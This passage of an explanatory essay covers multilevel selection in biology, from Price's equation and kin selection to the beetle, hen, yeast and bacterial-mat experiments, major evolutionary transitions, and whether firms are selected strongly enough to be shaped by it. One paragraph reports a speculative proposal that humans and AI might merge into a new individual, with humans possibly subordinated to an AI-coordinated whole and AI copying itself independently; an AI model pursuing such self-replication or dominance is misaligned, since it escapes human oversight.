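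Even when groups differ at first, the advantage may not last. If groups A and B never mixed and could grow without limit, the overall share of cooperators would peak at about 58 per cent after three generations and drop below half by the sixth. By then nearly every animal would belong to group A, where the share of cooperators would still be falling. For cooperation to last, something has to keep producing groups that differ, such as animals leaving home and settling with others of their own kind. The biologist John Maynard Smith, another critic of group selection, made this point in 1964 with a model of mice that breed inside haystacks for several generations before they disperse and mix. He assumed that selfish mice would by then have taken over any haystack that had them, so unselfish mice could survive only in haystacks that started with no selfish ones.

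### Offspring or daughter groups?

The example measures a group's success by how many offspring its members have. Counting how many new groups it founds can give a different ranking. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, repeats an illustration by the philosopher Samir Okasha in which two groups each produce twelve offspring. The first group's offspring form four groups of three, and the second's form three groups of four. The two groups are equally successful if we count offspring, but the first is more successful if we count new groups.

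Biologists call multilevel selection MLS1 when fitness is counted in members' offspring and MLS2 when it is counted in daughter groups. In MLS1, the group can be little more than a setting that affects how well its members do. It doesn't have to reproduce or even last, so strangers who share a shelter for one winter would be enough. MLS2 requires groups that found other groups resembling them, as honeybee colonies do by swarming. The selection that made organisms what they are looks much more like MLS2. But *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance of altruism in microbes* points out that in practice experimenters often impose MLS2, although it also fits some natural processes, such as groups turning into new kinds of individual.

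Gardner thinks the two counts agree if we measure success by expected genetic contribution to the distant future. A group's contribution is the sum of its members' contributions, so we get the same total whether we add up daughters or daughter groups. If groups of four survive better than groups of three, each animal born into a group of four counts for more. This measure works well for genes but is less helpful when a group passes on something that no member carries, such as a written constitution.

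He also finds a difficulty with colonies like those of honeybees, whose queens, workers and males differ in their prospects for reasons unrelated to their genes. Members can therefore be compared only with others of the same kind. This means there may be no single measure of the whole colony's fitness, except in special cases, such as when all its members are genetically identical.

### Kin selection gives the same total

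Many biologists explain altruism without mentioning groups. An animal that helps its relatives also helps the copies of its genes that they are likely to carry, and selection can favour helping for that reason, which is what "kin selection" means. According to a rule that W. D. Hamilton proposed in the 1960s, altruism spreads if

rb > c,

where c is the cost to the altruist, b is the benefit to others and r is their relatedness. In the general version of the rule, r is a statistical quantity. It measures how much an animal's own trait tells us about the traits of those it interacts with, whether or not they share recent ancestors.

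The rule gives the right answer for the two groups above. The average cooperator lives in a group where 68 per cent cooperate, and the average non-cooperator in one where 32 per cent do. (These figures count each animal as a member of its own group, as the fitness formula did.) The difference, 0.36, is r. With b = 2 and c = 0.5,

rb − c = 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22.

Multiplying by the variance of the trait among individuals, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, gives 0.055. Price's terms for the two groups also add up to 0.055 (0.135 − 0.08). Price's method divides this total into effects between and within groups, while the other method divides it into the effects of an animal's own behaviour and of its companions' behaviour.

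Hamilton's rule also shows how much sorting the cooperators need. With these fitness losses and gains, they spread only if r is above 0.25. If animals form groups of ten at random, r is only about 0.1, because an animal's own trait is linked to its group's only through the animal being one of its ten members. Cooperators would have to end up together more often than they do in random groups, which most commonly happens when relatives live side by side.

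Gardner concludes that the long dispute over kin selection and group selection was "largely over nothing". Tooby (2012), in *Genic Selection and Adaptationism*, sharply criticizes group selection, but he too accepts that models of it are equivalent to one family of kin selection models. Van Veelen and colleagues (2012) deny the equivalence.

### What the two sides still dispute

Equal totals don't show which description gets the causes right. Tooby holds that, kin selection aside, no trait can evolve if it lowers the average fitness of the individuals that have it. In the example, cooperators average 1.86 offspring and the others 1.64, so one could say that cooperating simply benefited the individual. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, who defended group selection in *Unto Others* (1998), call this the averaging fallacy. In every group the cooperators have fewer offspring than their groupmates,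 and they have a higher average overall only because the groups differ. The averages are correct, but they aren't enough to predict what would happen if the animals were rearranged. With five cooperators in each group, cooperators would average 1.5 offspring and the others 2.

Sober and Wilson compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every part of a set of data reverses when the parts are combined. Their example is the University of California at Berkeley, which seemed to discriminate against women until statisticians looked at each department separately and found that women tended to apply to departments that admitted few applicants of either sex. Gardner thinks the comparison is poor because Berkeley's overall figures were misleading about the cause. Groups with many altruists do well as a result of their altruism, so the overall figures for the groups reflect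 a real effect.

Another dispute is whether cooperators make a sacrifice. In a group of ten, each cooperator adds 0.1 to p and so gives every member, itself included, 0.2 extra offspring. If cooperating also reduces its own offspring by 0.5, it ends up with 0.3 fewer. If the reduction were only 0.1, it would end up with 0.1 more, but its groupmates would gain 0.2 without giving up anything. Price's equation would still show cooperation losing within the group, though the cooperator would be better off than if it had done nothing. Tooby sees no sacrifice in cases like this. He imagines a lottery in which a one-dollar ticket returns a dollar on average and a four-dollar ticket returns sixteen. Four people with a dollar each would pool their money out of self-interest. He also noted in 2012 that nobody had established a clear case of a human genetic trait that loses within groups and spreads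 because it helps them.

The covariance can also be positive when group membership has no effect on anyone's fitness. Suppose that fast deer have two offspring and slow deer have one, whatever herd they live in, and that two herds of ten contain eight and two fast deer. The herds' mean fitnesses are 1.8 and 1.2, and the covariance is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Price's equation counts this as selection between groups, but it is just Williams's herd of fleet deer. Contextual analysis avoids the problem by testing whether the group's make-up affects an individual's fitness when the individual's own trait is held fixed. In this example it doesn't. Gardner objects that this method treats the individual as the unit under selection, so it doesn't measure group selection in the traditional sense. That may be true, but the method is more useful for finding out whether living in a particular group matters.

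Tooby also objects that nature isn't arranged in neat levels. The two-level equation puts each animal in one group, but over its lifetime an animal may belong to a family, several hunting parties and hundreds of partnerships for exchanging favours. Selection through one of these groups might favour behaviour that selection through another opposes.

For collectives, the most important disagreement is over whether groups can be well designed while their members still compete. According to *Ecology and multilevel selection explain aggression in spider colonies*, most evolutionary biologists accept that selection between groups can promote cooperation, and the open question is whether selection within groups destroys the resulting adaptations. Gardner shows that selection can be relied on to improve groups' fitness only when there is no selection within them. He therefore expects groups to look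 designed for their own success only if something, such as genetic identity among the members, nearly eliminates competition inside them. Robert Boyd and Sarah Mathew argue that although worker bees sometimes lay eggs of their own, many features of insect colonies, such as the cooling systems of termite mounds, make sense only as serving the colony. The two views are compatible if the remaining competition in such colonies is weak. But some selection on a group is not enough reason to expect it to be well designed, and the group may do things that help its members against one another and leave it worse off.

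### Beetles and hens

Experimenters can avoid some of these disputes by doing the selecting themselves. Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, kept separate populations of flour beetles and selected among whole populations every 37 days. In one treatment Wade selected for more adults per population, and in another for fewer. Wade also measured how selection among individual beetles affected population size. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20.

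This is good evidence that groups can respond to selection. The selected trait, population size, belonged to the group rather than to any beetle, though it must have depended on how the beetles treated one another. For example, flour beetles eat eggs of their own species, which feeds the eater and shrinks the population. Selection within the populations seems to have worked against the selection for large ones. According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* in livestock, Wade's groups responded to selection in both directions even though their members came together at random, while individual selection was not effective.

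A hen in a crowded cage may lay more than her cage mates partly because she pecks them and takes their food. Breeding from the best layers can therefore produce aggressive flocks that lay fewer eggs in total. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) selected hens by the performance of whole cages instead. Starting in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, Muir housed hens with the same father together, nine to a cage, and bred from a family or rejected it according to how the whole cage did. For comparison, an unselected line was kept in single-bird cages.

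In the second generation, 68 per cent of the hens in the selected line died within a year. By the sixth, 8.8 per cent did, about the same as the 9.1 per cent among unselected hens that had no cage mates to peck them. Most of this improvement had come by the third generation. Yearly production rose from 91 to 237 eggs for each hen housed, mostly because the hens survived about twice as long during the year (348 days instead of 169), but they also laid about a third more eggs per day. Muir suggested that farmers might no longer need to trim such hens' beaks.

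Unselected hens in shared cages would have made a better comparison, since changes in feeding or disease between generations could explain some of the fall in deaths. These changes are unlikely to account for most of such a large fall. However, the experiment doesn't favour group selection over kin selection, because the hens in each cage were at least half-sisters and Muir was therefore selecting families as well as groups.

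Groups responded to selection in all the work that *Experimental studies of group selection* reviews, often as strongly as individuals do. Selecting individuals sometimes backfired. Breeding from the plants with the largest leaves produced plants with smaller leaves, perhaps because the large-leaved plants had grown by stunting their neighbours. But *Group Selection has the Potential to Increase Yield and Resource Use Efficiency*, a trial with cereal crops, acknowledges that its control groups were not good enough to rule out other genetic causes for its effects.

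These experiments show what can happen when somebody decides which groups reproduce and prevents them from mixing, but not how often anything similar happens in nature. According to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, group selection works best when groups are small, their members are closely related, migrants are rare and failed groups die out completely. Most biologists think this combination is too rare for group selection to explain much cooperation, although the question remains open.

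### When chance outweighs selection

Selection between groups may also be so weak that luck matters more, especially when there are few groups. Suppose that there are always 200 groups, that every new group is a copy of an existing one, and that a new variant appears in one of them. If the variant makes no difference, each group has an equal chance of being the ancestor of all later groups, so the variant spreads to all of them with probability 1/200, or 0.5 per cent. If groups with the variant found new groups at a rate higher by a proportion s, a standard approximation from population genetics gives the probability as

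(1 − e⁻²ˢ) / (1 − e⁻²ᴺˢ),

where N is the number of groups.

| Effect of the variant on founding new groups | Chance that it spreads to all 200 groups |
|---|---|
| 1% worse | 0.04% |
| 0.1% worse | 0.4% |
| No effect | 0.5% |
| 0.1% better | 0.6% |
| 1% better | 2% |

Among 200 groups, selection hardly matters when a variant's advantage or disadvantage is 0.1 per cent, because a harmful variant is still two thirds as likely to take over as a useful one. At 1 per cent, selection has a clear effect, since the useful variant is about fifty times as likely to take over as the harmful one. The change happens gradually around s = 1/(2N), where s is the size of the advantage and N is the number of groups. For 200 groups, that is 0.25 per cent. With 20,000 groups, an advantage of 0.1 per cent would make a variant forty times as likely to take over as one that made no difference. So an advantage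 large enough to shape insects or bacteria can be outweighed by chance among a few hundred collectives.

Luck matters even in a very large population, because a new variant starts out rare. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) points out in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that the chance of such a variant spreading is roughly twice its advantage. A variant with a 3 per cent advantage therefore still disappears about 94 times out of 100.

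Copying errors set another limit, which more groups would not remove. Suppose that a share x of groups have a useful trait, that groups without it found new groups at a rate lower by s, and that each new group fails to inherit the trait with probability u. In Price's equation, the covariance is then sx(1 − x), and copying errors contribute −ux. These balance when

1 − x = u/s.

If the trait gives an advantage of 1 per cent and one copy in a thousand loses it, a tenth of the groups will lack it at any time. If one copy in a hundred loses it, the errors cancel the advantage and the trait disappears, unless groups sometimes regain it. A trait is therefore weakly selected if its advantage is well below 1/(2N), so that chance determines whether it spreads or disappears, or if its advantage is below the rate at which copying errors remove it.

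DNA easily passes the copying test, with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation. Groups that pass on their practices by example probably make far more mistakes, and the mistakes compound. If a group relies on a hundred practices and each has a 99 per cent chance of reaching a daughter group intact, only 37 per cent of daughter groups will inherit them all. Poor copying also limits how far selection can build on its earlier results. Yudkowsky calculates that a gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and only then can another gene that depends on it start to spread. If groups no longer resemble their ancestors after four generations, the effects of selection can accumulate for only about that long, however long the groups compete.

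## How have groups of organisms become single individuals?

Copying errors and competition among members limit what selection can make of a group, but every animal is a group of cells that overcame both. A human body consists of about thirty trillion cells, whose ancestors lived and reproduced alone. Biologists call such changes major transitions, after a 1995 book by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, lists the usual cases: genes joined into chromosomes, two ancient microbes merged into the eukaryotic cell (the kind with a nucleus, found in animals and plants), single cells gave rise to bodies, and some insects formed colonies. After each transition, things that used to reproduce on their own reproduced only, or mostly, as parts of a larger whole.

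In the evolutionary sense used here, a collective is an individual if it varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a unit, and its parts have largely stopped competing. In terms of the two-level Price equation, nearly all selection is then between groups, and almost none remains within them. Being an individual in this sense doesn't imply having experiences, and an oak tree qualifies as much as a dog does.

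Rainey distinguishes fraternal transitions, which unite relatives such as the cells of a body, from egalitarian ones, which unite unrelated partners such as the two microbes. Relatives share most of their genes, so their main difficulty is organising a life cycle in which the group reproduces. Unrelated partners must also tie their reproduction together, or each will do better by exploiting the other.

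### How the members stop competing

Random groups of ten had a relatedness of only about 0.1, which leaves about nine tenths of the variation in a trait open to competition inside the group. Most animals start life as one cell, so their bodies have no such variation, apart from mutations that arise as they grow. The single-cell bottleneck also removes the variation those mutations create, because the next body grows from one egg and starts with a given mutation in every cell or in none. A mutation that harms the body can then no longer spread at the expense of healthy cells beside it.

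Early in development, many animals also set aside a germ line, the cells that will become eggs and sperm. A skin cell that mutates and multiplies leaves no descendants in the next generation, because skin cells don't become eggs or sperm. Plants don't set aside a germ line early, so a mutant shoot can flower and set seed, but rigid cell walls keep the mutant cells from spreading through the rest of the plant.

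Honeybee workers police one another. They can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Take any gene in a worker. Her own son carries a copy of it with probability 1/2, and a son of the queen with probability 1/4. For another worker's son, the probability is 3/8 if the two workers have the same father and 1/8 if they don't. If the queen has mated with n males who father equal numbers of workers, the average for other workers' sons is about

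1/8 + 1/(4n),

which is below 1/4 whenever n is more than 2. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males, so the average is 0.15 or less. A worker's genes therefore do best if she has sons herself, but they also do better if the queen has sons than if other workers do. Francis Ratnieks argued in 1988 that workers in such colonies should stop one another from reproducing, and honeybee workers do this by eating eggs that other workers have laid. Kirk Visscher estimated in 1989 that only about one honeybee male in a thousand is a worker's son. Policing makes the colony more unified, but the calculation that explains it refers only to each worker's relatives.

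Unrelated partners don't have shared genes to align their interests, but a shared fate may do so. A gene on a chromosome, for example, is normally copied only when the whole chromosome is. Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, descend from one of the two microbes that formed the eukaryotic cell. They have lost most of their genes and can no longer live outside the cell. Conflict returns where partners share only part of their fate. In some plants, mitochondrial genes prevent the plant from making pollen. Mitochondria usually pass to the next generation through the ovule, so they lose nothing when the pollen fails.

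*Design for an Individual* (Watson, Levin and Buckley, 2022) argues that genetic uniformity does not fully explain how groups become individuals. Planarians are flatworms that can reproduce by splitting in two, without a single-cell stage, so their cells accumulate genetic differences over many generations. They still develop and behave as single animals, and cancers are rare in them. A bacterial colony that grew from one cell is genetically uniform, yet hardly anyone would call it an organism.

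### When cells compete again

A bottleneck restores uniformity only once per generation, so the cells of a body that lives for decades have plenty of time to compete. Suppose one cell in a million carries a mutation that lets it leave 10 per cent more descendants per round of division than its neighbours. After about 145 rounds, mutant cells will be as common as normal ones. Cancers grow in roughly this way, although tumours usually need several mutations. Selection among cells favours the tumour until the body dies from it, which kills the tumour too.

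Rainey describes cancer cells in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that pass from one animal to another and have evolved as separate lineages over many generations. These cells began as parts of an individual and became something like parasites. This reverses the transition from separate organisms to a single individual, at least for the cells that left.

Cancer also involves a failure of communication. Watson, Levin and Buckley cite experiments in which disrupting the electrical signals between cells caused cancerous growth, and others in which restoring the signals reversed it without any genetic change. So to stay together, a body may need to maintain the signals that coordinate its cells as well as suppress selection among them.

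### Yeast that stay together

In 2012, William Ratcliff and colleagues tested how hard it is for single cells to take the first step towards multicellularity. *Competing metabolic strategies in a multilevel selection model* describes how they grew baker's yeast in a nutrient-rich liquid and repeatedly transferred only the bottom fraction to start the next generation. This favoured clumps of cells, which sink faster than single cells. After a few transfers, snowflake-shaped clusters dominated the populations. Large clusters reproduced by shedding smaller ones, without first breaking up into single cells.

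A group can become an individual in as little as seven days and through only one mutation, according to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*. The mutation disables the gene *ACE2*, so new cells stay attached to their mother cells. When a branch breaks off, all its cells descend from the one at its base, so the new cluster has in effect passed through a single-cell bottleneck. Because this bottleneck follows from the cluster's shape, nothing had to evolve to keep cheats out.

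A longer experiment followed these clusters for 600 days. *Proteostatic tuning underpins the evolution of novel multicellular traits* reports that researchers deleted *ACE2* from a strain of yeast, started five populations from it and selected for fast sinking every day. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* reports that the clusters became 20,000 times larger and 10,000 times tougher than their ancestor. Their cells packed less densely, which reduced jamming, and the bonds between mother and daughter cells grew larger and stronger. The branches also became entangled, so a cluster could break only if many bonds broke at once. *Morphological Entanglement in Living Systems* reports that entanglement evolved in all five populations.

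*Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* finds that cells deep inside such a large cluster avoid starving because the cluster's metabolism changes the density of the surrounding liquid and makes it flow, which brings in food. The flow appears in any cluster that is large and active enough, so it may be a by-product of size rather than an adaptation for keeping the group alive.

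The yeast results call for some caution. The review *Aspects of Multicellularity in Saccharomyces cerevisiae Yeast* reports that baker's yeast had multicellular ancestors, so the clusters are a return to an old form of growth. Another yeast species also evolved clusters under this kind of selection, in all ten populations and within about 70 generations, but *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* reports that single-celled free riders persisted alongside them. The researchers also selected for large size from the first day. The experiments show that cells can easily form groups and that selection can then greatly improve those groups, but they provide less evidence about how selection on groups would begin without an experimenter.

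### Reeds in a pond

Snowflake clusters reproduce when they break, but many groups of cells have no such way of making new groups. In the theory of ecological scaffolding, the environment can at first provide one. Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, explain the idea with a pond full of reeds. Bacteria form a floating mat around each reed, and the gaps between reeds keep the mats separate. Sometimes a mat sinks and cells from another mat colonise the empty reed. The new mat may resemble the one its cells came from. The mats therefore vary, multiply and pass on traits, although no bacterium has evolved anything that makes this happen.

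Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues tried this with glass tubes in place of reeds in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (2014). Their bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, uses up the oxygen in still broth. Mutants that overproduce cellulose stick together in a mat at the surface, where there is air. Then other mutants that have stopped making cellulose appear. They benefit from the mat without helping to hold it up, and once there are too many of them, it collapses.

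The team treated these cheats as a primitive germ line. Each generation began with one mat-forming cell type, whose mat had to last six days and produce some cheats. The researchers moved these to a fresh tube, where the cheats had to give rise to new mat-formers within three days. One type of these new mat-formers founded the next generation. A lineage that failed at any stage went extinct, and a surviving lineage replaced it.

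After ten generations a single lineage had replaced all the others, with the help of a genetic switch. A gene needed for making cellulose contains a run of seven identical DNA letters. The lineage's DNA repair gene, *mutS*, no longer worked, so copying often added or dropped a letter in that run. One such error turned cellulose production off, and another turned it back on. In a second treatment, the researchers removed the cheats and let mats reproduce only through mat-forming cells, and no such switch evolved.

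The researchers also reported that the groups' fitness had risen while that of their cells had fallen, which they called fitness decoupling. Several of them later questioned the phrase. *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022) argues that the two can't diverge, because a group's descendants consist of its cells' descendants, so both counts must agree over the same period. On this view, the groups evolved a different tradeoff between traits such as fast cell growth and traits that help a group complete its life cycle.

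Doulcier and colleagues then continued the winning lineage for ten more generations, alongside a version whose switch they had disabled by repairing *mutS*. They grew 48 cultures of each in standard tubes and 48 of each in tubes about twice as wide, where mats collapsed far more often (40 out of 96 in the first cycle, against 3 out of 96). Lineages with the switch went extinct less often in both kinds of tube. Without it, the lineages in wide tubes almost died out, and all the survivors descended from one second-generation tube in which a new switch had evolved, based on a different repair gene.

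Lineages that had the switch and stayed in standard tubes got worse, and their mats collapsed more often by the end. They had started close to the best they could do, so most changes would have been harmful. Few of them died, so there was little selection among lineages to remove such changes. That might explain the decline, though ten generations is a short time to judge from.

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) selected lineages of the same bacterium for their capacity to evolve. Each lineage had to keep switching between making cellulose and not making it, through new mutations, and successful lineages replaced those that didn't switch in time. Eventually a stretch of DNA evolved that mutated up to 10,000 times as often as before, which allowed rapid switching. A cell gets no immediate benefit from a site that will mutate usefully later, so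 selection among cells alone can't easily explain this. But selection could prepare the lineages for future switches only because the researchers alternated the two demands regularly, so that future conditions resembled past ones.

All these experiments depended on keeping the lineages apart. When Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues let cells from different lineages compete during dispersal, in *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, selection favoured fast cell growth at the expense of traits that helped groups. The experiments also relied on the tubes and transfers throughout. The bacteria evolved their own means of switching between life-cycle stages, but they never began founding new groups themselves.

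### Can selection build the group it presupposes?

Watson, Levin and Buckley think that most explanations of how groups become individuals are circular. Selection on groups can explain why a cell gives up its own reproduction for the body, but only once there are bodies that reproduce and pass on their traits. Bottlenecks and germ lines help to make groups into units of selection, so selection on those units can't explain how such features first arose. Before the transition, only the cells can evolve, and selection doesn't favour a cell's traits for their future benefit to a body that doesn't exist yet.

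They accept that scaffolding avoids the circularity, but it depends on luck in finding the right pond. Cells that can change how they group might also evolve to disperse, which would undo the scaffold. Kin selection explains why relatives cooperate once they live together, but not how they came to live together. Snowflake yeast seem to meet part of this challenge, because one mutation produced both the group and its bottleneck, though it is harder to see how a single mutation could produce a beehive.

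Their own answer is that selection on the members can organise the relationships between them, in much the way that learning organises the connections in a neural network. A simplified version goes as follows. Each member i of a community is in one of two states, sᵢ = +1 or −1, and its payoff is

uᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to member j. A small increase in wᵢⱼ changes the payoff at the rate sᵢsⱼ. If the connections are heritable, selection on member i alone will therefore strengthen its connection to j when their states agree and weaken it when they differ. Neuroscientists know this as Hebb's rule, or "neurons that fire together wire together".

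Suppose something keeps disturbing the community, and each time the community settles into an arrangement that no member can improve by changing alone. Each arrangement leaves a trace in the connections. Features that many arrangements share leave the strongest traces, so the community becomes more likely to settle into arrangements with those features, including some it has never been in before. These arrangements often have a higher total payoff.

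The most striking evidence is a 2019 simulation by Daniel Power of an ecosystem in which the abundance of each species represented placing a certain digit in a certain square of a Sudoku puzzle. Species whose placements together broke a rule, such as two sixes in one row, competed strongly. At first the ecosystem settled into poor solutions. Power then let natural selection act on how individual species affected one another, while repeatedly disturbing the system. In many cases the ecosystem came to solve puzzles that people find very hard, although selection did not act on whole ecosystems.

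This shows that a collective can become better organised when selection acts only on its members, but the ecosystem didn't reproduce and its species remained separate units. Watson, Levin and Buckley say that none of their models has yet produced a transition. They think the models lack the necessary division of labour, in which no role is good in itself. If a pair of cells needs one germ cell and one body cell, each cell should take the role the other doesn't. This is the same exclusive-or relation as in the example of the two card players. A cell therefore benefits from inheriting the ability to adopt whichever role its neighbour hasn't, rather than a fixed role. Selection has produced this ability in a model of two cells, but the cells were genetically identical, so the model assumed much of what needed explaining.

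To compute an exclusive-or, a network needs some depth, meaning that some members influence others more than those others influence them. This makes the proposal harder to complete, because members who each pursue their own payoff are guaranteed to raise the total when influence is equal in both directions, but not when it is one-way. Several pieces of the theory have separate models that haven't been combined, and it isn't yet known how policing or bottlenecks fit in. An extension of this work, natural induction, would drop even the selection on members, but the account of transitions still depends on that selection.

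### People and AI as a candidate

Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg proposed in 2025 that people and AI systems might come to form a new evolutionary individual. They compare this with the merger that produced the eukaryotic cell, and humans could become subcomponents of an entity that AI coordinates, according to a Santa Fe Institute brief, *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025). In his 2026 article, Rainey says that the combination itself would have to reproduce and have heredity. An AI system that companies keep updating, and that never has offspring, could act as a scaffold but wouldn't meet either condition. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Rainey imagines an institution supplying the heredity by giving children devices with algorithms copied from their parents' devices. The partners would also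 need a shared fate and, if AI systems could copy themselves independently, probably some form of policing. Today's nearest equivalents, such as children inheriting a parent's phone and its settings, fall far short. Rainey adds that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that humans would end up in the role of the nucleus rather than the mitochondria, and he calls the analysis speculative.

### Did it have to be selection?

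Every known transition involved selection. This is weaker evidence that selection is necessary than it may seem, because for most of the history of life nobody existed who could design a collective or write its rules. If biologists had found a hundred more transitions, those would presumably have involved selection too, and we still wouldn't know whether a collective could become unified without it.

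The mechanisms that hold bodies and colonies together also solve a problem caused by their members' reproduction. Bodies need a bottleneck because mutant cells can multiply inside them, and bee colonies need policing because workers can lay eggs. A collective whose members didn't multiply inside it would have less need for these mechanisms. Its members might still pursue their own ends at its expense, as strategic voters do on a committee, but a contract or a rule might be enough to stop them.

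Even in biology, a whole can hold together in circumstances that selection never prepared it for. Watson and Levin describe the kidney tubules of newts, which are normally about eight cells around. When experimenters made the cells much larger, fewer cells formed a tubule of the same width, and in the extreme case a single cell bent round on itself to form one. Researchers have also assembled living structures from genetically different cells. These structures can move and act as wholes, although they have no ancestors of their own kind. But in both cases the cells inherited their ability to work together from animals that had undergone selection, just as the shaken-out bees inherited theirs from earlier colonies.

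So a collective can be unified without having undergone selection itself, provided its members already have the right dispositions. It is hard to tell from biology whether those dispositions could exist without any past selection, since every living cell has a history of selection. The transitions support the narrower claim that where members reproduce and can gain at the expense of the whole, something has to prevent them from gaining in this way. Complex adaptations of the whole have so far appeared only where wholes competed with one another for a very long time.

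## Are firms, states and cultures selected strongly enough to be shaped by it?

Firms compete, and some of the worst go bankrupt, but this may not be enough selection to shape firms the way natural selection shaped bee colonies. Perry Metzger, whom Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, held that there is selection pressure wherever several actors compete for limited resources and can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky replies that the amount of pressure also matters, because complex adaptations need a lot of it over a long time. He lists seven conditions that together are enough to produce such adaptations.

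| Condition | Do corporations meet it? |
|---|---|
| They replicate | Barely: some spin off divisions, but most leave no offspring |
| Their characteristics vary a lot | Yes |
| They vary a lot in how much they reproduce | Partly: they vary more in how long they last and how big they grow |
| Characteristics and reproduction stay correlated | Doubtful: what works in one decade may fail in the next |
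| Offspring inherit characteristics faithfully over many generations | Hardly |
| Births are frequent | Yes, though it is mostly people, not older firms, who found new ones |
| All this continues through many iterations | No |

Yudkowsky mostly discusses heredity and the number of generations. Much of a corporation's character comes from its leaders, and a chief executive can't be copied when the company splits. Even if corporations copied themselves perfectly, he estimates, they would be at most ten generations into their evolution, far fewer than the 768 that his example gene with a 3 per cent advantage needed.

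He accepts that selection happens. Incompetent firms go bust, so the surviving firms are probably more competent on average than all the firms that were founded. But stars that explode young are also missing from the night sky, and nobody expects the remaining stars to contain intricate machinery for burning longer, because whatever made them last doesn't pass to new stars.

Yudkowsky also compares how much information selection and design contribute. Each bit halves the possibilities, so if seven firms in eight fail, survival contributes at most three bits. A complex feature such as a supply chain takes hundreds of bits to specify. In biology, mutations are random, so selection has to supply all the bits. In a company, people work out most of the supply chain by thinking, and bankruptcy adds a few bits by removing companies that chose badly or were unlucky.

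In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern makes the related argument that firms vary and die but can't copy themselves. If they could, the best firm of fifty years ago would have copied itself into one industry after another, and every business today would descend from it. Instead, efficient firms exist alongside inefficient ones for decades. A spun-off division may lack whatever made its parent successful, and a firm that changes hands tends to keep its old character. Gwern adds that the Medici bank's troubles look strikingly like those of banks today.

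The efficiency gaps are good evidence that something is blocking selection, but they don't show what. Good firms may be hard to copy, as Gwern says, or customers and lenders may tolerate bad ones. Both arguments also leave out a point made by a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, that companies can copy one another's successful ideas without anything like reproduction. But this copying can be slow even when the idea is good. Another commenter replied that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, although W. Edwards Deming and others had been promoting it since the 1930s.

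### How companies die

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, followed more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database and as dead when it stopped. The risk of dying was roughly the same at every age. If that risk is λ per year, the share of companies still alive after t years is

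S(t) = e^(−λt),

and half of them are gone after (ln 2)/λ years. The half-life was about ten years in every business sector, which corresponds to a risk of about 7 per cent a year. Different methods gave half-lives from 7 to 12 years, and the lowest figure left out companies that outlived the study.

Most of these deaths were not clear failures. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1 per cent of them, bankruptcy for 4.5 per cent and liquidation for 3.5 per cent. An acquired company often carries on inside its buyer, and its former owners may have made a lot of money from the sale.

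These figures allow a rough check on Yudkowsky's handful of bits. Sixty years is six half-lives, so if every death were a failure, surviving that long would supply six bits. If only bankruptcies and liquidations count, the risk of failure falls to about half a per cent a year, and surviving sixty years supplies about half a bit. The truth is probably in between, because the database lists 28 per cent of deaths as "other" and some of those companies must have failed. Both estimates are far short of hundreds of bits. But the study leaves out companies that failed before reaching the stock market, and selection may be harsher at that stage.

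Suppose half of a cohort of companies are sound, with a 5 per cent risk of dying each year, and half are shaky, with a 15 per cent risk. The average risk starts at 10 per cent but falls to about 6 per cent after twenty years, because the shaky companies disappear first. Daepp and colleagues found no such fall, and if anything slightly fewer deaths in the first few years. Either lasting differences in quality have little effect on whether a listed company disappears, or companies deteriorate with age by about enough to hide the effect. Some researchers expect deterioration, because old firms accumulate rules and stale relationships, or because they adapt to conditions that then change.

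Some lasting differences between companies clearly matter, because those that started larger lived longer. The constant rate also doesn't fit very old companies. Daepp and colleagues calculate that, at a risk of about 10 per cent a year, 4,500 out of a hundred million companies would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. Yet some companies, especially in Japan and Europe, have lasted for centuries. Kongo Gumi, supposedly the oldest, dated from 578 and went into liquidation in 2006.

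### Do better firms grow faster?

Selection can also act through growth, if efficient firms take customers from inefficient ones that stay in business. Economists look for this by dividing an industry's productivity growth into two parts. With sᵢ for firm i's share of the industry, πᵢ for its productivity, and a bar for the average of the values at the start and end of the period, the change in the industry's average productivity is

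ΔΠ = Σ s̄ᵢ Δπᵢ + Σ π̄ᵢ Δsᵢ.

The first sum measures improvement within firms, and the second measures the effect of firms growing or shrinking relative to one another. This is close to the Price equation, with firms as the groups.

For example, two firms each have half of an industry. One produces 100 units an hour and the other 60, so the average is 80. A few years later, each produces 4 more units an hour, and the more productive firm's share has grown to 55 per cent. The average is now 86. Of the 6 extra units, 4 come from improvement within the firms and 2 from the shift towards the more productive one.

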